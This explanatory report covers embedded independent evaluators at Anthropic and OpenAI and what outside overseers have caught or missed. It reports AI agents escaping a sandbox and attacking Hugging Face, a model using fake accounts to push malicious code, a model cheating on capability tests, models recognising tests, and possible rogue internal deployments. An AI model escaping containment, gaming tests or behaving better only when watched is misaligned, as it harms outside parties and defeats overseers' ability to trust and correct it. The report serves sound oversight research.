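Embedded assessment is meant to narrow the gap between what a company and outsiders know about the company's models. Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun receiving "employee-like" access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that they work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment and can use its internal tools, but that the company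 can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

METR's earlier terms were much weaker. On October 20 it published a review that its staff had agreed to before the announcement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they had worked only from Anthropic's internal Risk Report, the company's own account of the dangers its models pose. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, though it redacted nothing.

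METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The evaluators saw extensive internal data, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the report's findings depended on the missing material. Readers therefore know roughly how much they can't see, but they have to trust METR's judgement about it.

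Besides METR, Anthropic's outside evaluators include SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic was also in early talks with several other organisations. It says evaluators should not hold equity in a company they assess or depend on it financially.

### Four organisations at OpenAI

A year earlier, OpenAI's contracts required evaluators to get written approval before publishing and treated their work as the company's confidential information, according to excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). OpenAI offered to pay all of the evaluators regardless of their findings, though some declined payment.

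Pressure for deeper access grew in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, the company published its priorities for outside assessment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). OpenAI wanted assessors to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. It also wanted time to fix problems before an assessor published them, and the right to request redactions.

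On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups' work centres on alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend, and on the safeguards that should catch a model that doesn't.

Apollo Research has the widest assignment. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the measures that keep them under control. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other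 way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed, and can set its own priorities within the limits of the access they agreed. The two organisations have also agreed in outline on a second assessment, which will test the monitors.

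Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, begins a six-week pilot with OpenAI in early December. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the pilot assesses the quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, such as those for deception and for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how developers score its work. Transluce's staff can read models' raw reasoning and many transcripts from past training and testing. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and must approve each team member.

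Transluce also accepted a serious restriction on publishing. It will examine at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use, but may publish results only about released models. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive the full findings. If the worst problem is in an unreleased model, Transluce will report it to the committee but not to the public or other overseers.

Goodfire studies the activity inside models and will use its methods to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire declined. Goodfire may find faults that nobody else can, but its work for OpenAI's engineers is a weaker public check than an independent audit.

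### Is the access "employee-like"?

Transluce states that its own access is limited, and critics say the same of the programme as a whole. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts the assessors in Apollo's pilot, the assessors must bring in the company before any substantive conversation. This rule may well deter employees from sharing information that reflects badly on the company.

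OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not pre-approved. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The disagreement sharpened in December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training". Faisal reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access the company had intended to give, and that discussions were continuing. Nightingale thought the access was too limited to test the claims Apollo was supposed to assess. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo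 had said earlier that the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

Some of this dispute may be about timing. OpenAI's announcement divided Apollo's work into two stages, so a narrow start could still lead to broader access. But OpenAI promised access like an employee's, and on the published terms it has not kept that promise. Mowshowitz agrees but still welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to let in four credible organisations.

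### The overseers compared

| Overseer | Examines | When | Access | Who pays | Can it publish? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety teams | Dangers in the company's safety policy | From training onwards | Broadest | Developer | With company approval | Only if leaders agree |
| Company boards | Findings of staff and evaluators | Any stage | Through staff and evaluators | Developer | If they choose | Yes |
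| METR at Anthropic | Company's risk claims; speed of AI research | Development and internal use | "Employee-like" | Must not depend on Anthropic's money | Yes, after redactions | No |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Alignment, safeguards, monitoring | Training and internal use | Agreed models, records and staff | Transluce unpaid; OpenAI covers its computing | Yes, with redactions and possible delays | No |
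| CAISI | Mainly security risks | Before and after release | By agreement | US government | Within its agreements | No |
| UK AISI | Security risks, safeguards, loss of control | Before and after release | By agreement | UK government | Within its agreements | No |
| EU AI Office | Compliance with the AI Act | Mainly once a model is on the EU market | Can demand documents and the model | EU | Within confidentiality rules | Yes, in the EU |
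| California | Safety plans, incidents, risks of internal use | Before release and after incidents | Developers' filings | State | Anonymised summaries | No |
| New York, from January 2027 | Safety plans, incidents | Before release and after incidents | Developers' filings | State | Yearly reports | No |

The overseers with the best access have no power to stop a developer. An evaluator at Anthropic or OpenAI who finds a grave danger must persuade the company's leaders to act, or publish the finding and hope that outside pressure persuades them. In the terms of von Neumann's networks, nearly all the checks pass through one final component, which the developer controls. The AI Office provides a second way to intervene, but only over a model's use in Europe, and a model can do harm inside the company before it goes on sale anywhere.

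### Which questions have more than one examiner?

Two bodies back each other up only if they examine the same question and each gathers or analyses its own evidence, so the nine rows in the table do not amount to ninefold redundancy. Reading the developer's conclusions is not enough, which means that most of what state officials do with safety plans doesn't count. The review by Jurkovic and colleagues doesn't count either, because they could find gaps in Anthropic's argument but not facts that Anthropic had left out.

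METR's November work at Anthropic counts as an overlapping check. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the company's report and extensive other non-public data, so METR could form its own view of how much AI was speeding up research instead of only assessing Anthropic's. The data still came from Anthropic's systems, so the overlap was more in the analysis than in the data.

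Outside testing before a release often provides stronger redundancy, because the evaluators generate new evidence. In 2025, OpenAI supplemented its own tests of GPT-5 with outside assessments of five areas, including deception, planning laboratory work, and cyberattacks. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. CAISI and UK AISI can also run their own tests for security risks.

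On other occasions OpenAI deliberately avoided duplicating work. Before publicly releasing its gpt-oss models for download, it trained versions to be as dangerous as possible to see what a malicious user might achieve. Few organisations outside the major developers could run this experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead. The reviewers improved the experiment, but without a second one they could have missed a dangerous ability that OpenAI's training failed to bring out.

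The best-covered questions are whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it deceives people during testing. Coverage is thinner for what happens inside a company before release, a gap that OpenAI's new programme is meant to address.

### Do OpenAI's four assessors duplicate one another?

Constantin reports that OpenAI expected assessors to take different parts of a safety case according to their expertise. The published assignments largely follow this division of labour, but they overlap at several points.

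| Question | Outside assessors who examine it |
|---|---|
| Does training lead models to misbehave? | Apollo, METR, Goodfire |
| Do tests bring out misbehaviour? | Apollo, METR, Transluce |
| Do OpenAI's own alignment tests miss problems? | Transluce, METR |
| Would monitors or a model's written reasoning reveal misbehaviour? | Apollo, METR (second assessment) |
| Have models misbehaved in internal use? | Apollo |

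Four of the five questions have at least two outside assessors. In each case their work overlaps without being duplicated, because they approach the question differently. Apollo looks for one kind of misbehaviour, the subversion of control, throughout development. METR looks for many kinds in one training run, while Transluce checks whether the company's tests measure what they should. If Littlewood and Miller's result for software also applies here, that variety is an advantage.

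The table makes the programme's checks appear to overlap more than they do. Two assessors who ask the same question can catch what the other misses only if they study the same model. METR's first assessment concerns a single training run, so it and Apollo would not back each other up if Apollo studied a different model.

The December dispute also matters because the work is so thoroughly divided that narrowing one assignment can leave a whole question without an outside check. If Apollo's work shrinks to one part of one model's training, it would examine the first question at most. Monitoring would then depend on METR's second assessment, which the parties have agreed only in outline, and nobody in the programme would examine whether models have misbehaved in internal use.

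### What the overseers share

Even when two bodies examine the same model, a single cause can make both miss a danger. Most of these shared causes come from the developer.

The most important constraint on outside evaluators is access. OpenAI chooses the assessors, approves Transluce's staff and decides whether Transluce gets anything beyond the initial agreement. Suppose that a developer's records contain no evidence of 5% of dangers, and that each evaluator independently misses 10% of the rest. One evaluator will miss 14.5% of all dangers and two will miss about 6%. Ten will still miss about 5%, because they all rely on the same incomplete records. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. This doesn't restore the missing evidence, but other overseers can use it to decide where to look.

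Confidentiality limits what overseers can learn from one another. An evaluator at one company can't easily check another evaluator's reasoning if most of the evidence is redacted. Confidentiality also weakens rivalry between evaluators, because outsiders can't compare their findings. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their underlying evidence as possible. Outsiders could then tell competent evaluators from lenient ones, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring lenient ones. Cotra accepts that limited staff and trade secrets make full openness impossible. Even METR's report on the incident left out the prompts its investigators had used.

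Overseers also share tests. OpenAI's 2025 account mentions METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete, and SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio now works with Anthropic as well. A widely used test makes models easier to compare, but if the virology test doesn't cover some dangerous skill, every overseer who relies on it will miss that skill. Apollo and OpenAI may similarly share assumptions about what scheming looks like, because they have worked together on training methods meant to prevent it.

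Several evaluators can miss the same problem because of when they have access. Until recently, most outside testing happened shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the most severe risks come from models a company is already using internally, and many depend on the company's procedures, which a test of the finished model can't examine. Embedding evaluators helps, but the pilots are short. A problem that first appears in a training run next spring would fall outside both Transluce's six weeks and METR's first assessment.

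Skilled staff are scarce too. METR has six people at Anthropic, and Apollo planned to send six to OpenAI. These are small teams for overseeing companies whose models change every few months. If new overseers recruit from the same few organisations, their staff will bring the same training and habits. Evaluators may also have worked for the developers before or hope to work for them later. OpenAI's protocols address this with conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

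Finally, METR is involved nearly everywhere. It has staff inside Anthropic, is one of OpenAI's four assessors, and examined several companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Those companies shared their most capable internal models and raw reasoning, and approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. Because METR has seen inside several companies, it can notice when one lacks a safeguard the others consider routine, which an evaluator of a single company could not do. But if METR's methods miss a kind of problem, they will miss it at every company METR examines, and a reader who sees METR's approval in several places may mistake it for several independent opinions. METR also needs each company's continued cooperation, so a quarrel with one could end the comparisons that make its position valuable.

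## What have outside overseers of frontier AI caught, and what was missed?

Since 2025, outside overseers have found some dangers that developers had overlooked. In other cases they drew different conclusions from a developer's own evidence, or noticed a problem only after it had caused harm. METR was involved in most of these cases, so they are better evidence about a few organisations than about outside oversight in general.

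### Dangers that a second look revealed

UK AISI made one of the clearest catches while testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. It asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

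In making this catch, the extra overseer itself became a hazard, like the exploding engines Downer describes. UK AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and run it without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. UK AISI no longer gives models internet access as standard in these tests.

Anthropic already knew of the underlying faults. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incident partly to motivated reasoning and to a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The company had described both in earlier system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. UK AISI added evidence of how much trouble those faults could cause outside a laboratory.

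When UK AISI tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it found a single attack method that drew out forbidden cybersecurity help across the harmful requests OpenAI had supplied, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). In October, METR reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring after a trial exercise, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

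Preparing for an outside review sometimes exposes incidents that a developer's own search missed. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, staff assembling transcripts to share with METR noticed a set that the search had overlooked, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

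A developer's rivals can act as overseers too. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in simulated scenarios and published their findings at the same time. They looked at misuse, sabotage, self-preservation and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), no model seemed seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved most reliably, while its GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse.

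A rival has skilled staff, its own tests and a commercial motive to find faults, and few other outside evaluators have all three. It also has a reason to soften its criticism if the other company is about to publish a report on its models. The exercise is harder to count as a catch than UK AISI's tests, because OpenAI may already have known which of its models were easier to misuse. The models were also already public, so the results came too late to affect their original release.

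### Different readings of the same evidence

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR reviewed the argument in May and found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

Part of Anthropic's case was a survey about how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's more basic objection was that the argument dealt with full automation, but AI could speed up research substantially before then, which might also be dangerous.

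METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but supplied much of the support for it. It agreed because its own tests suggested that the model could not do the work, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's prepared changes to the report. In its updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still found the support inadequate. Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (August 2026) had a new threshold for automated AI research and new procedures for reviewing risk reports. These changes came after METR's criticism, but the criticism may not have prompted them.

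In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the August report's section on misalignment. Anthropic had argued that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely in its models, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from less severe misalignment. The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. They were also not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk.

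The disagreement about reasons matters more than the shared verdict, because the risk depends on which reasons hold. Suppose, for illustration, that limited capability, good training and monitoring each have an independent one in ten chance of failing to prevent a catastrophe. The chance that all three fail is then one in a thousand. If only limited capability is worth relying on, the chance of failure is one in ten, and it will rise as models become more capable.

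METR's November review, on automated research, had much better evidence but produced a similar split. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to METR, much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from the accompanying assessment had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it.

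### A model that cheated on its test

If low risk depends on limited capability, overseers need a way to measure capability. METR gives a model software tasks that would take a person different amounts of time, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's "time horizon".

When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. The model exploited faults in the test or broke its rules instead of solving some of the tasks. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

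| How METR scores detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. OpenAI notes that cheating had been a smaller problem with GPT-5.4, whose estimate fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after people reviewed its successes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest estimate was more than 20 times the lowest.

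METR still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress. This was a sensible fallback, but it made the outside assessment partly dependent on OpenAI's own data. Relying on the trend also makes it hard to detect a model that departs from it.

Cheating is only one reason measurement has become difficult. The same month, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident answer would take more time, tests and information. Anthropic had a similar problem because its best task-based tests had become too easy for its models, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026),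 a reading of the report for security specialists.

By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. Developers and outside evaluators are therefore losing some of their best measurement tools at the same time. Adding another evaluator with the same kind of tests would do little to solve this problem.

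METR thought more serious faults in GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have come to light, because the model cheated and concealed its misbehaviour clumsily enough for people to notice, and because OpenAI had found incidents by monitoring its internal use of the model and shared them. But METR would be more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to hide it. A fall in the number of detected incidents would therefore not necessarily mean that models were behaving better.

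### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) escaped from an isolated testing environment at OpenAI. They broke into Hugging Face's systems to find material that would help them complete a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several earlier signs of trouble.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training find unintended ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. An OpenAI team sees some of this. |
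| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to a test in progress. They decide that they don't need to stop it. |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff discover that agents have taken control of an internal software service, and shut it down. |
| July 7 | The cybersecurity tests resume. |
| July 8–13 | Agents reach the internet again and break into Hugging Face. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that an unidentified AI system has attacked it. |
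| July 19–20 | OpenAI notices suspicious activity and connects it to the attack. |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role. |

OpenAI's monitoring raised alarms, but the people who received them did not see how serious they were. OpenAI concedes that some early signs could have led to a faster response. Von Neumann's point about the last component applies here, because more detectors would have helped little if the same staff had made the same decision about each alarm.

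Hugging Face, the victim, had no duty to oversee OpenAI, but it announced the attack three days before OpenAI noticed the suspicious activity. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret" (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). OpenAI then brought in the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine how the models had behaved. Like the panel that reviewed the 737 MAX, these outsiders knew where to look because the harm had already happened.

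The facts mostly support Apollo Research's argument that tests of finished models could not have caught the problem. The main source of the problem was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so it would not have reached a pre-release test. It also trained while agents could already exchange messages and reach the internet.

But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, and METR had noted its tendency to cheat and get around restrictions. A test of a finished model can reveal such a tendency, though not a weakness in the developer's network. METR had also assessed four companies in February and March and concluded that their internal agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. It expected such deployments to become harder to stop within months.

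An outside evaluator working inside OpenAI might have seen the June alert, but OpenAI's own staff saw it too, so the evaluator would have helped only by judging it differently and persuading someone to stop the test. Apollo Research gives one reason an outsider may judge such alerts differently, which is that recognising a model that schemes takes skills that building models does not, and an outside group can develop those skills across several companies. Apollo also accepts that developers understand their own training runs far better than outsiders can.

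The incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI also had a common cause. In each case, testers had switched off safeguards to measure the model's full capabilities, and the model had a way onto the internet. UK AISI provided that access on purpose. In Anthropic's four incidents, it came from a misconfiguration, and one outside partner had built all the tests. Another tester that followed the same practice would carry the same risk.

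### Models that recognise tests

A safety test may be of little use if the model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, or test recognition. Tests often contain clues, such as a file that looks like part of a scoring program. If a model detects these clues and behaves better than it otherwise would, the evaluator will record good behaviour, and so will a second evaluator with different staff, funding and methods if its tests contain similar clues.

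When a model recognizes tests, evaluators who have nothing in common can all go wrong, because the model adapts to each of them. This common-mode failure has a different cause from the shared errors of AI judges, which arise because the judges resemble one another.

A model's ability to recognise tests does more damage to oversight if it tends to recognise different evaluators' tests together. Suppose five evaluators each give a dangerous model one test, and the model behaves well only in the half of all tests that it recognises. If it recognises each test independently of the others, all five evaluators will see only good behaviour about 3% of the time. If a shared clue reveals either all the tests or none, this will happen half the time, however many evaluators there are.

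Models now recognise tests much more often than they did in early 2025. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported rates of 1% to 2% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. A model did more covert harm when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested, and less when they increased it. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the awareness themselves.

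Apollo's tests of GPT-5.5 show how hard the results can be to interpret. Apollo led the model to believe that high scores might cause OpenAI to block its release or remove some of its abilities. GPT-5.5 still answered nearly every question correctly, so it did not seem to be underperforming on purpose. But OpenAI reports that in 52% of these cases, the model's written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison cases. It is therefore unclear whether the model was being honest or answered correctly because it knew the test measured honesty.

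In October, UK AISI and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested and that newer models behaved better. They disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models recognizing that they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum. Another evaluator could repeat the tests and confirm the improvement without settling its cause. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation of its argument that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

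A model can also make the opposite mistake and take real systems for a simulation. In Anthropic's four incidents, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but Claude was attacking real systems. Anthropic told Congress that the misconfiguration explained these incidents better than misaligned goals did, but later backed away from that statement, according to a list of criticisms discussed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The company's August account blamed both poor security and the model's faults. Bad behaviour in a supposed simulation is ambiguous too, because a model may do things there that it would not knowingly do to real people.

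*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Conitzer, 2025) argues that tests can predict a model's behaviour in real use only if their designers account for the possibility that the model understands its situation and reasons strategically. The paper recommends using game theory to check the arguments that developers base on test results. Apollo Research (2026) wants evaluators to have deeper access, including to a model's internal workings, so that they don't have to rely on its behaviour alone.

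IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* points out that much of what researchers currently know about deliberate underperformance comes from reading models' written reasoning, which gives evaluators another shared dependency. If training rewards a model for reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning whatever it intends, misleading every evaluator who reads it. METR praised OpenAI for not training GPT-5.6 Sol against its reasoning. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* says that Anthropic's August disclosures include many cases in which training did put this kind of pressure on its models' reasoning.

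### Why nobody knows how much overseers miss

Published cases make overseers look better than they are. Overseers can usually publish something about a danger they catch, but a danger they all miss goes unreported until it causes visible harm or somebody searches again. Anthropic's fourth incident went unnoticed from January to August. The company also disclosed in August that a gap in one of its automated safeguards against chemical and biological misuse had gone unnoticed for eleven months, ai.rud.is reports.

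Some catches also stay hidden, which biases the public record in the opposite direction. The companies in METR's February and March assessment could withdraw without a public announcement. METR also admits that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main findings. It stands by its conclusions, but readers can't tell how many problems the companies fixed quietly, or whether a company with worse results would have stayed in.

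Statisticians can sometimes estimate what two searches both missed, a method ecologists use to count animals. If one overseer finds *a* problems, another finds *b*, and *m* of them are the same, the estimated total is

total = *a* × *b* / *m*.

Suppose one overseer finds 20 problems in a model, another finds 15, and ten are on both lists. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap gives an estimated total of 30. The overseers found 25 different problems between them, so about five remain undiscovered. However, this method assumes that the overseers find problems independently. If both tend to find the same easy problems, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. The method also requires full lists of what each overseer found in the same model, which confidentiality rules usually keep from the public.

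Anthropic's repeated search is a rare case where outsiders can compare two attempts. The first search found three of the four incidents now known. The second covered about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a rough filter selected. Anthropic reports that the second search found all four incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but Claude was reviewing other Claude models' work and may share their idea of what is acceptable. Unauthorised internet access also leaves clearer traces than deception does.

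Overseers often can't agree on what they should have found when checking for deception and other threats to human control. Cotra points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that training may simply teach models to do well on the tests that companies report. Nobody has measured the miss rate of METR, Apollo, UK AISI or any other overseer of frontier AI, or how often two of them miss the same danger.

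## How can overlapping AI oversight be arranged to catch more errors?

In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Neither specified how many evaluators there should be or whether any two should examine the same thing. Extra evaluators will catch more errors only if their mistakes differ and each still has a reason to work hard. Developers are also unlikely to tolerate evaluators for long if they raise too many false alarms.

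### The case for a single overseer

A government could put its money and best people into one strong body. If that body approved a dangerous model, everyone would know whom to blame, as Finer wanted in the 1940s, and it would have no other body to leave the work to. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that organisations lose control of AI when nobody in them is in a position to refuse. It calls for a named person behind every consequential decision, so that committees don't obscure who is responsible. It also calls for an outside check, so it is not arguing for a single overseer, but its concern applies to having many evaluators who can all give warnings but can't stop anything.

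Scarce expertise is another reason to concentrate oversight in one body. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), written largely at the AI governance institute GovAI, notes that few organisations are qualified to work inside a developer, and that doing so takes their staff away from research and pre-release testing. One team of six specialists may find a flaw that two teams of three would both lack the skills to find. A single body that visited every company could also pass on what it learned to the others. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), companies that exchange safety information directly risk breaking antitrust law, so they need an intermediary.

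Every additional evaluator can also leak secrets. If each had a 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, five would have a combined chance of nearly 10%. Evaluators inside a company may overhear things unrelated to their work, and they can take know-how with them without copying a file. Company laptops, activity logs and waiting periods before joining a competitor reduce the risk. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a well-restricted evaluator could in some respects pose less risk than an employee, who may be free to move straight to a rival.

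When a single oversight body fails, no other body can catch its errors. It can be captured by the industry it oversees, which might begin with dependence on fees, and the Office of Thrift Supervision drew much of its budget from Washington Mutual's. It can also lose its funding, as the Office of Technology Assessment did in 1995, after Congress had created it in 1972 for advice on science. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* gives this example and adds that President Biden's executive order on AI did not survive the first week of the Trump administration. A body can also be wrong, as the FAA was about the 737 MAX.

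Asterisk concedes that spreading authority across institutions can also slow down good policy. One of its examples avoids most of that delay by involving a second institution only when the first is slow. Under the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, an employee who suffers retaliation complains first to the Department of Labor, but can go to federal court if the department has not decided within 180 days.

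That kind of backup works because a missed deadline is obvious. An evaluator can overlook a danger without anyone noticing, so a second evaluator has to look before anyone knows it is needed. The argument for a single body is therefore much stronger for making decisions than for finding dangers. One named person or board can decide whether to release a model, while several evaluators supply the evidence.

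### Several evaluators inside one company

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter published on September 18, 2026, calls for every frontier company to host several evaluation organisations and let them report how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's employees. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Some of the signatories work for organisations that would do the evaluating.

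Publishing disagreements between evaluators would encourage them to be more careful, for fear of being shown up. The letter's other conditions mostly protect evaluators' independence. An evaluator should have no other significant business with the company, accept no payment that depends on its findings, and have funding that would continue after an unflattering report. It should also be able to speak to the board without going through management.

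The signatories want several organisations spread "across a range of priority risk areas", but a company could comply by giving each one a separate area. No two would then examine the same question, so there would be no differing conclusions to publish. The letter also includes no rule for what happens when one evaluator objects and another does not. A false alarm would therefore lead to an awkward report rather than a delayed release, but so would a true alarm if the company ignored it.

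Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years, which would ease the shortage of evaluators. But Accenture earns its money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so outsiders will reasonably want to know what other work it does with Anthropic.

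Charnock and colleagues go into much more detail than the letter does, setting out seven questions that a developer and an evaluator need to settle before work begins.

| Question | Their recommendation | Likely effect where evaluators overlap |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of AI agents used inside the company, the limits on those agents, and alignment | Evaluators who all cover this minimum back each other up |
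| How do they gather evidence? | From systems, staff and documents, with access unless the company gives a reason to refuse | They depend less on the developer's selection |
| How long do they stay? | Continuously | Fewer gaps, but more risk of growing too close to the staff |
| When do they look harder? | After serious incidents or major changes | Effort goes where the risk has changed |
| What terms protect them? | Agreed access, editorial control and protection from lawsuits | Less reason to soften a finding |
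| What do they publish? | Detailed reports at least every quarter, with narrow redactions | Outsiders can see who found what |
| Who receives serious findings? | A named senior employee, then the board | Someone has to answer for ignoring a warning |

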